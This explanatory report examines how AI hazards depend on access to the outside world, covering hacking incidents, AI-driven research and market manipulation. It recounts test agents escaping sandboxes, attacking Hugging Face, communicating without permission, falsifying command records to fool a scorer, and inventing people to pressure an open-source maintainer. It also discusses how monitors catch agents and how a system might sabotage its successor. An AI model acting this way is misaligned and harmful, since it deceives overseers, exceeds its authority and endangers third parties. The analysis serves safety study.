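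- It can find zero-day flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them, with no human help. A zero-day flaw is one that the software's makers don't yet know about, so no fix exists.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, from beginning to end, when someone gives it only a general goal.

These conditions involve different amounts of contact with the outside world. A model could meet the condition about flaws using only copies of software in a sealed laboratory. Carrying out a full attack involves a target that responds, although it could be a realistic replica.

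OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that it had, and described the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to develop exploits from known flaws. OpenAI worried that some of these flaws had been in Astra's training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI began reporting to the software's maintainers. In expert-led tests, Astra also took control of a computer through a hardened web browser and gained full privileges on a hardened operating system.

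OpenAI writes that Astra can do these things "with the right tools and access". The Critical rating therefore describes what the model could do if it had them, and it would still apply if OpenAI disconnected Astra from everything. Sharkey and colleagues would call this kind of capability absolute.

An outside test by Irregular, a security company that tests models for several AI developers, gave more moderate results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% on evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. None of Astra's attacks on fully hardened targets succeeded. These results may be compatible with OpenAI's, since the two companies may have meant different things by "hardened", and a model can reach the Critical level through flaw-finding alone. But the evasion score suggests that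 active defenders, whom AISI's ranges omit, would still make a large difference.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a flag. OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards it uses with customers because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

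Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer meant to be isolated from the internet and from agents on other tasks. The agents could reach one internal server, which had limited internet access so that it could download software packages for them. Since May, agents in training had been using flaws in the server to reach the internet and leave each other messages. On 4 July their activity overloaded the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, erasing the messages, and resumed testing before the staff in charge understood how far the isolation had failed. By 8 July the agents were communicating again.

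Wijk and colleagues, two researchers from the testing organization METR and one from Redwood Research, investigated the week that followed. They counted roughly 1,200 agents, which exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the 1,200 ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one. They obtained a limited amount of private data and login details for the company's messaging platform, and some agents copied private test data into a public dataset. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. Its security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed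 an intrusion by an attacker it could not yet identify.

OpenAI traces the behaviour mainly to cheating on tasks that looked impossible. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without exploiting anything, but they had read a research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. They attacked Hugging Face mostly to look for information about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so the agents could have handed theirs in days earlier and passed.

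OpenAI also blames the agents' readiness to adopt goals from one another and their habit of communicating without permission, which it thinks grew out of training in authorized teamwork. One agent stopped because attacking Hugging Face seemed outside its task, and continued after another agent sent it the word "GO".

The investigators had six days at OpenAI and far more material than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. The model had taken part in the attack, and they say they can't rule out that it misled them. It made errors they did not catch for some time, and they expect others remain. They also worry that the anecdotes it selected are too charitable to the agents.

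### A connection that testers opened by mistake

OpenAI (2026) also disclosed two incidents at outside organizations that test its models. One took place at Irregular, which reported it to OpenAI on 29 July. The models were given a capture-the-flag challenge and told that they had no internet access, but they did have access because the test environment was misconfigured.

The challenge involved a fictional target whose name happened to match a real web address. A model broke into the real website through a basic security flaw, apparently treating the site as part of the simulation, and then found and used login details for it. The model did not need to escape from anything to do this. Irregular found no effects beyond the site's own data, though its audit was still under way when OpenAI published its notice. Irregular also knew of related incidents in the same environment with models from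 other AI companies, which OpenAI did not name in its notice.

### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test from late July in which agents running on seven models attempted a hacking challenge 122 times on two cyber ranges. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

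In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). These rates should not be read as forecasts, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent and the runs were not independent. Later agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left online.

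In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were careful.

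AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, when its security team saw unusual data leaving a test system, and it stopped all the runs within about an hour. By then the behaviour had gone on for up to three days. AISI had no real-time monitoring of the agents' actions.

AISI attributes the behaviour to the agents persisting with a hard task when nobody had ruled out the routes they found. In some runs, errors in the instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve without going outside it. These errors can't fully explain the behaviour, since agents in other runs behaved the same way with correct instructions. According to OpenAI's notice, the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but did not specify how the agents could use the open internet.

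Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thought the result "entirely unsurprising" for agents with open internet access and no hacking filters. He was more surprised that AISI had given them that access. His lack of surprise at the result is reasonable for attacks on computers, because AISI had told the agents to act as hackers. It is less reasonable for the invented people, because AISI had never before seen an agent aim such deception at real people.

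Anthropic has also recently reported incidents. AISI considered these alongside its own and OpenAI's, and concludes that harm may come from capable agents that exceed their authority inside a research setting, as well as from people who misuse public models.

### Whether the damage depended on a connection

The damage in all of these cases required a live connection. An equally skilled agent with no route to the internet could not have reached Hugging Face or the website in Irregular's test, so the hazard is interaction-dependent by the criterion set out earlier. The agents' skill also mattered. AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits it was too slow to reconsider as models improved.

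However, the connections came about in three ways. AISI granted one on purpose, Irregular left one open by accident, and OpenAI's agents created theirs by exploiting flaws in a package server they had been given access to for ordinary use. A list of the access OpenAI intended to give would have included that server but no websites.

This makes it harder to compare a skilled system that has access with the same system without it. With mathematics or persuasion, the developer can usually remove the access and expect it to stay removed. Hacking is partly the skill of gaining access that somebody has denied, so a system that is better at hacking may gain access on its own. In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, the internet was within the agents' reachable capabilities, although OpenAI had kept it out of their contextual ones. A hacker who gains access can also use it for aims unrelated to computers.

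The agents still relied on access that people had given them. OpenAI's agents got out through a server that the company had connected to both the sandbox and the internet because many tasks require the agent to install software. A sandbox without such a server would have given them much less to exploit. OpenAI's response to the incident includes stricter isolation, so that compromising one service is no longer enough to reach the internet.

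OpenAI is also relying on monitoring. It ran its current monitoring system, which reads the text a model writes while working out what to do, on records of the incident. OpenAI reports that the system would have alerted staff more than a day before agents entered Hugging Face's servers. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI improved the system after studying this incident, so the system may do less well on an unfamiliar one.

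### Misaligned aims or tasks pursued too far

Some of the people closest to these incidents don't think the agents intended harm. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report on the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been mapping out what it could do, with some caution. AISI similarly says that its agents acted to complete their assigned task.

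The Irregular case fits this reading best. The model had been told in its instructions that there was no internet, and it attacked what looked like its assigned target. It was pursuing the aim its testers intended but was mistaken about a fact. By Carlsmith's standard, that is closer to incompetence than to misalignment, even though the model was competent at breaking in.

This is harder to say about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had told the agents to use only the specified flaw, and said that they would fail if they used any other approach. Before joining the attack, many agents wrote that it was unethical or outside their task. One wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" and then "Yet goal solution". OpenAI intended the agents to solve the tasks, but they pursued a passing score by whatever means. The two aims lead to the same behaviour when a task is solvable. When it isn't, an agent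 that aims to solve the task reports that it can't be done, while an agent that aims for a passing score looks for a way to deceive the scorer. OpenAI did not intend the second aim and rejects it, so the agents meet the definition of misalignment used here.

Some agents went beyond that aim and deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information that would help the rest. Wijk and colleagues also found falsified records of commands in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they analysed. These falsifications were small tests of a method the agents planned to use on the automated scorer. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

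However, some agents refused to take part, and some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agents wanted power over people or planned anything beyond their tests. They very persistently pursued a narrow aim that their developer would reject. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, nevertheless calls the attack a major warning shot and says it may be the last we get.

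AISI's case remains unclear because AISI can't yet tell when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people. An agent does nothing wrong by inventing a colleague to fool a character in a simulation, but the same message is fraud if the agent knows that the maintainer is a real person.

The difference affects what developers should fix. If agents go too far because a task is impossible, developers can remove impossible tasks and reward agents for stopping, and OpenAI is doing both. It also found that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when it ran them with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT users get. If a system has a misaligned aim that doesn't come from the task, better tasks would remove one occasion for harm but leave the aim in place.

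Test results conflict on whether newer models behave better. After the incident, OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks along with tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra attempted supply-chain attacks against open-source maintainers in other tests.

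Both results may be right, because Astra may be more restrained in one setting than in another. OpenAI modelled its test on the Hugging Face incident, so a model could pass it and still go too far on a task with different incentives.

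## Research and development

A hacker can rehearse most of an attack on a copy of the target, because copied software behaves almost exactly like the original. A simulated liver, by contrast, contains only what its builders already know or assume, so researchers eventually have to run tests on living tissue. A misaligned AI system trying to invent something dangerous would also need physical tests.

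### Four stages of research

Suppose a company wants a stronger glue for aircraft parts. A chemist reasons about which kinds of molecule might hold metal together, and a computer simulates thousands of candidates and ranks them. A technician makes the best few, glues strips of metal with them and pulls the strips apart. If one glue does well, a factory produces it by the tonne and aircraft builders start to use it.

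| Stage | Source of new information | What it needs from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Reasoning from known facts | Nothing beyond those facts |
| Computation | Simulations and existing data | Computing power |
| Physical experiment | Measurements of real materials or living things | Equipment, supplies, and people or robots to handle them |
| Production | Factories, customers and accidents | Suppliers, workers, buyers and often a regulator's approval |

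Real projects move back and forth between these stages. If the simulation leaves out water, it might highly rank a glue that turns brittle in damp air, and running it again would repeat the mistake. The chemist discovers the problem when the strips come apart on a wet day, and she goes back to theory with information the simulation lacked.

A brittle glue is harmless until someone uses it to hold part of an aircraft together. Similarly, a misaligned system confined to theory and computation can produce only a design. The design may still be dangerous if somebody else tests it and makes the product, but an untested design is much less likely to work. Experiments also involve technicians and suppliers, who may ask what the product is for.

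A system can avoid some of this contact by learning how real materials behave from measurements that laboratories have already published. But the data may not cover the question the system needs to answer.

### Amodei's limits on intelligence

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* how much a very intelligent system could achieve and how quickly. He imagines a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. It runs as millions of copies and has no body, but it can control laboratory equipment through a computer. He thinks such a system would still depend on other things, much as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots.

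He lists five limits. The first is the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. The second is missing data. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. The third is that some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a brilliant forecaster could predict only slightly further ahead than people can now. The fourth comes from people, through laws, clinical trials and reluctance to change habits. The last is physical law, which rules out travelling faster than light and sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information.

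Four of these limits apply to any system, but the human limit depends partly on the system's aims. Amodei says that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or hurt people, and he leaves the unaligned case to discussions of risk. A misaligned system might skip the clinical trial and test a drug on people who had not agreed to it. It would still need someone to give them the drug, and it would have to hide what it was doing, which could use up some of the time it saved.

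Despite these limits, Amodei expects AI to do more than analyse data. He expects it to work as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and runs them through laboratory robots, or by telling people what to do as a professor tells graduate students. He also thinks a few discoveries, such as new methods of measurement or gene editing, drive more than half of progress in biology, and that having many more talented researchers could increase the rate of these discoveries at least tenfold. His evidence is that the same few people often make such discoveries, and that the discoveries often come years later than they could have. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, for about 25 years before anyone realized it could edit genes.

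The limits may also weaken over time. A clever system could learn from cells in a dish what once required live animals, or it could help to build a bigger particle accelerator. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* goes further and doubts that anyone can be confident that most of these bottlenecks are unavoidable. This seems a fair objection to any fixed estimate of the delay, but a weaker one to the claim that research needs contact with the world, because building a new accelerator or developing a new laboratory method requires more contact than using existing ones.

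### Amdahl's law

The computer scientist Gene Amdahl gave his name to a formula for how much a whole job speeds up when only part of it gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that part becomes.

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, of which people spend 60 thinking and 40 waiting for experiments. If an AI system thinks 50 times faster, the thinking takes 1.2 weeks but the experiments still take 40, so the whole project is only about 2.4 times faster. If another project consists of 95 weeks of computation and 5 weeks of experiments, speeding up the computation 50 times shortens the project to 6.9 weeks, which is about 14.5 times faster.

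| Share that gets faster | 10 times faster | 50 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 14.5 | 20 |

In the first project, even a system that thought instantly would save only another 1.2 weeks. Beyond a certain point, more intelligence saves much less time than a faster laboratory would.

The formula assumes that the amount of slow work stays the same, but a better researcher may need fewer experiments. If the system in the first project chose its experiments well enough to finish them in 20 weeks, the project would take 21.2 weeks and the speed-up would be 4.7. The system could also run independent experiments at the same time. But if one essential experiment takes six months, the project can't take less than six months.

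Anthropic has encountered this limit in its own work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude began writing code faster than people could review it, so review became the slowest step. The company could speed up by reviewing less, but review also protects it against harmful code. An AI developer under pressure to work faster may therefore remove a safeguard.

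Amdahl's law also can't be used to judge whether a project is safe. A system that has to wait 40 weeks for experiments still gets its results if somebody runs them, but if everyone refuses, it never gets them, however fast it computes.

### A biology trial with novices

A person who follows a model's instructions can run experiments for it. How well this works depends partly on whether the person can turn written advice into laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that together stood in for making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and language models, and the other 76 to use the internet without language models.

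The main test was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). This difference is far too small to suggest that the models reduced success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

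The study was too small to settle the question because so few people succeeded in either group. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. Given the low rate in the internet group, they estimate they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Some of the other results suggest a modest benefit. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in one analysis and estimated that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

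Novices may have struggled partly because they could not tell good advice from bad. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the tasks, and Hong and colleagues suggest that experts would have been better at noticing such errors and asking useful follow-up questions. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show the hand movements involved.

The trial ended in August 2025, so its models are now more than a year old. Participants mostly used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, because GPT-5 came out two weeks before the trial ended. Newer models might make fewer errors. The researchers also provided an equipped laboratory and the materials, which a real novice would have to obtain. They warn against using the results to estimate the worst risk from the most advanced models.

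A misaligned system could also look for a trained biologist instead of a novice. A biologist would get more out of its instructions but would also be more likely to recognize a dangerous project and refuse. The system might avoid refusal by dividing the work into harmless-looking parts for several people, though it would then depend on all of them.

### The disputed enzyme discovery

AI agents can already do the computational part of some biological research very quickly. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* announced that Claude agents had found a previously unknown system of enzymes "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system is in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria and has repeats like those of CRISPR.

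Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a large database of DNA sequences for interesting examples of one type of enzyme. About 950 agents searched for 21 hours, found 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20. One agent then noticed a repeating pattern beside the gene for an unusual enzyme. Anthropic says such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

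Nobody yet knows what the enzymes do. Amodei wrote that they might be a new way to edit genes, but Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told reporters that the results so far don't demonstrate gene editing. As in the glue example, finding a candidate took hours of computation, but learning what it does will take experiments. Anthropic has its own laboratory for this work and says human scientists do all the work there, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026).

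Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who recently finished his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, soon challenged the claim of novelty, saying that his unpublished research contained "essentially the same finding". The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, which summarizes reporting by The New York Times, says that he dates his discovery of the enzymes to 2022. He also says that his group identified related molecules more than a year ago, using data from a 2022 experiment. Anthropic says its agents found these same data themselves.

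On either account, the discovery drew on a physical experiment that Claude had not run. The agents could learn from it because somebody had already run it in a laboratory and recorded the results.

The two sides disagree about what else reached Claude. Mestre had used Anthropic's models for three years and had uploaded drafts of his thesis and a paper about the enzymes. He worries that the company trained later models on these drafts. Anthropic replied that Claude does not train on users' conversations, that its molecular biology team has no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. The similarity of the findings doesn't establish whether Claude was trained on the drafts, because two groups that study the same data can easily notice the same pattern.

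If Mestre were right, a model would receive new experimental results through ordinary conversations. Its developer might believe it had no contact with laboratories while hundreds of scientists were sending it their data. The contact may soon become more direct in any case. The Insider reports that Anthropic's laboratory is also studying whether AI can control laboratory robots with little human involvement.

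### AI research on a developer's own computers

AI research needs much less contact with the outside world than biology does. To test a new training method, a researcher changes some code, trains a model and measures whether it improves. Because the model is software, the computational stage of the research is also the experimental stage. An AI system with no internet connection can therefore run real experiments on other AI systems, and its developer must give it the computers to do so if it is to be useful for this research.

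Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its own software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Anthropic tests each new model on an experiment with a fixed goal. It gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the original code 4 times faster.

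In a second test, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents more freedom, asking them how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one and letting them choose and run the experiments. The researchers measured success as the share of a performance gap that each team closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% using about 800 hours of combined work and $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer well to full-sized models.

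Anthropic also tested models' judgement about what to try next. It selected 129 moments from real projects at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and showed models the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the project ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly, this result does not show that the model has better judgement than they do. The improvement over Anthropic's best model five months earlier, which scored 51%, is more informative.

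Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, in September 2026. The index rates research tasks from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude did 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. It did more than 90% of the work at AL3 or above, and none of the work at AL5.

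The index relies on Claude to assess Claude. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic extracted about 15,000 tasks from internal records. Claude then investigated how much AI contributed to them, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to rate AI is risky and that there is no standard method. The rise since February could still be real if the ratings are too generous by the same amount each time.

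Staff surveys have a different weakness, which is that the answers may be inaccurate. In March 2026, the median answer among 130 Anthropic researchers was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an earlier Anthropic risk report, points to evidence that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately. METR also warns that AI could considerably speed up AI research before automating all of it, so a score of zero at AL5 is limited reassurance.

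### Two rejected papers

AI agents look less impressive in tests of open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions from two unpublished papers and gave each one to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had open internet access, five days (later extended to six), and $3,000 to spend on the model, plus money for experiments. The original papers' authors then reviewed the results as if for a leading conference.

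They rejected both papers, which scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. One reviewer called the experimental choices "bizarre". The other objected that the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after trying a few unsuccessful ones.

The agents had no trouble with the engineering. With almost no technical help, they ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty rented computers and sent drafts to online reviewing tools. This surprised the project's collaborators, most of whom had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

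The agents' judgement was much worse. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5, and both abandoned their most ambitious ideas within the first 10 hours. When automated reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. Both stopped with more than half their model budget unspent. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol later made similar mistakes on one of the questions.

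Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own methods. Still, Kirgis and colleagues describe the rejections as unambiguous, and some of the reviewers' main complaints also appeared in the agents' own automated reviews.

These results are compatible with Anthropic's. Claude does best when a computer can score each attempt, because it can then try thousands of changes and keep the ones that help. Neither agent in the two-paper study had such a score for its research question. Both had internet access, money and computers, so they lacked skill, and more access would probably not have fixed either paper. It is unclear how much of AI development needs open-ended judgement of this kind. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from many small improvements, which Claude is already good at finding.

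### Whether the feedback loop sustains itself

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is not certain, because even if machines did all the research, each improvement might be harder to find than the last, and progress could slow down.

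They ask when progress would speed up by itself, with no further growth in staff or computing power. In a simple version of their model, this happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

return to research × research effort gained from better AI × AI capability gained from better algorithms > 1

The first number is the ratio of growth in algorithmic efficiency to growth in research effort. Algorithms become more efficient when developers need less computing power to train an equally capable model. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and effort have both tripled each year, so they set the ratio at 1.

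The third number is about 6.5. The Epoch Capabilities Index measures capability by combining scores from many tests. Tripling efficiency raises a model's score on it by about 7 points, because 6.5 × ln 3 ≈ 7.1. The loop therefore sustains itself if 7 more points are enough to triple research effort. That requires each point to increase research effort by about 15%, since 1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15.

The second number is the hardest to measure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. If AI now makes Anthropic's researchers four times as productive, as they estimate, each point adds about 9% (ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.087). At that rate, 7 points would multiply research effort by about 1.9, well short of the threefold increase needed.

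On these figures, progress would slow if companies stopped adding people and computers. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, which would put the true figure even further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they believe the gain per point has been rising. They do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, and they call the whole calculation very rough.

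Several bottlenecks could slow the loop. People may still have to supply the judgement that the agents lacked in the two-paper study. Good training data may run short. Experiments also use a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of its models. Amodei's limits also apply here, because companies need factories, power stations and building permits to get more computers. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

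Some improvements also have limits. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. AI might therefore produce a short burst of progress on the parts of the problem it is good at, followed by a slowdown when other parts become the constraint.

Progress could also speed up in some skills and not in others. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and software, and more slowly at messier ones. A computer can also check hacking, because an attack on a copy of the target system either works or doesn't. Persuasion and laboratory biology need slower feedback from people and living things. If Cunningham and colleagues are right, research on a sealed computer could make AI much better at hacking well before it made AI much better at manipulating people.

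### Whether improving a successor counts as acting on the world

Suppose an AI system designs and trains its developer's next model entirely on sealed computers, without ever sending a message or using the internet. The developer then gives the new model an email account and releases it to a million users.

The first system acted on the external world when it changed the new model, even though any harm would come later. The new model is a separate computation, so it belongs to the first system's external world, and it continues to exist after the first system stops. This was already true while the first system was running, when nobody outside the company had felt any effect and the developer could still have deleted the new model.

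When an AI system helps develop its successor, the developer has to decide which system's access to restrict. In an example with invented figures, the first system has no internet connection and a one in 50 chance of giving its successor a harmful aim. A successor with this aim and an email account would cause an expected loss of $1 million, so the first system's work carries an expected loss of $20,000. The developer can't reduce this figure by cutting off the first system's internet connection, because it has none, but could reduce it almost to zero by keeping the successor off email. The hazard still depends on interaction with the external world, but the system that would interact does not yet exist when the developer sets the first system's limits.

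A successor is also harder to check than ordinary code. Reviewers can read a program line by line, but nobody can yet read a large model's aims from its billions of internal numbers. Unlike a program with fixed instructions, a successor can also respond to circumstances its designer never foresaw.

A misaligned AI system would favor a successor with the same goals, but human developers have not found a reliable way to give an AI system the goals they intend. If the system had no better method, it might build a more capable model with different goals. It would then have little reason to improve its successor beyond what its developers asked for, and some reason to do the work badly. It would not face this problem if it could copy its own weights into the new model.

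An AI system that does only what its developers ask can still increase the danger by working very fast, which brings more capable models sooner and leaves people less time to prepare safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues list this among the likely effects of a rapid acceleration.

People can still intervene between one model and the next, but they see little of the work directly. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens, and that month it blocked about one decision in 47,000, more than 20,000 in total. A second monitor flags about 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and people look at about 50 of the most serious. Whether this is enough depends on how well the automated reviewers choose those 50.

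An AI system's ability to change its successor's training data, training code or the tests it must pass is an affordance, like an email account. A developer can restrict it in the same way, for example by letting the system propose changes to the training data but giving only people the means to apply them. This would slow research, because human review is already the bottleneck.

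## Market manipulation

A share price depends on what people buy and sell, so a trader's own orders can change it. An AI system that understands markets well might therefore use that skill either to forecast prices or to move them, and moving them requires much more contact with the outside world.

### Forecasting a price and moving it

A system can forecast share prices using only a file of past prices and news. The forecast affects nobody until somebody acts on it. The system can move a price only if its orders, messages or other actions reach the market.

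A forecast can move a price if enough people follow it. When thousands of subscribers buy whatever a system predicts will rise, their buying pushes the price up, so a misaligned system could publish a false prediction to move the price.

*The Economics of Commodity Market Manipulation* (Pirrong, 2017) defines manipulation as intentional conduct that makes market prices diverge from their competitive level. Trades can also move prices without doing harm. If a trader hears that a mine has flooded and sells shares in it, the price falls closer to what the mine is now worth.

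In a well-known early experiment on AI trading from 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 act as a trader at a simulated firm. It traded on an illegal tip about a merger and then hid the tip from its manager. This was insider trading, but it would not count as manipulation under Pirrong's definition because the tip was true. The model is now more than three years old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

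### Manipulation by actions, information and trades

*Stock-Price Manipulation* (Allen and Gale, 1992) divides manipulation into three kinds. One is manipulation by actions, in which someone who controls an asset misuses it to change a price. For example, the managers of the American Steel and Wire Company sold borrowed shares in their own company and announced that its mills would close. After the price fell, they bought the shares back and reopened the mills.

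Manipulation by information means spreading false or misleading news. In *Stock Market Manipulations*, Aggarwal and Wu (2006) mention Jonathan Lebed, a New Jersey teenager who made $800,000 by manipulating stocks 11 times with messages on Yahoo Finance.

Trade-based manipulation involves only buying and selling. In August 2004, Citigroup placed orders to sell 11 billion euros' worth of European government bonds within two minutes, on a system whose rules required dealers to keep offering prices. It later bought back 4 billion euros' worth and made 15 million euros in profit. In spoofing, another form of trade-based manipulation, a trader places large orders without intending to complete them, so that other traders see supply or demand that doesn't exist.

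| Kind | Account and capital | Counterparties | Audience | Control of an asset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By actions | Only to profit | Only to profit | People who learn of the action | Needed |
| By information | Only to profit | Only to profit | People or programs that believe the message | Not needed |
| By trades | Needed | Needed | Traders who watch prices and orders | Not needed |

A misaligned system would need a trading account only to profit from manipulating a market. It might want the profit, since money can buy other kinds of access, but it might just want a company to fail. In that case, an email account or control of a factory could be enough, and a developer who had withheld only a trading account would not have prevented the harm.

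Pirrong treats corners separately from other forms of manipulation by actions because they have been so important in commodity markets. In a corner, a trader buys contracts for the delivery of more wheat, say, than the delivery location holds. The sellers must either ship in wheat at great expense or pay the trader to cancel the contracts. Pirrong counted 124 corners in the United States between 1867 and 1921. A corner can also ruin the trader, who may be left with a lot of wheat to sell after the price has collapsed. An AI system attempting a corner would need a lot of capital and good information about warehouses and transport.

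### A worked example

Suppose a share costs $100, and buying a share raises the price by one cent while selling one lowers it by one cent. After someone buys q shares, the price is 100 + 0.01q dollars, and the buyer has paid an average of 100 + 0.005q dollars per share.

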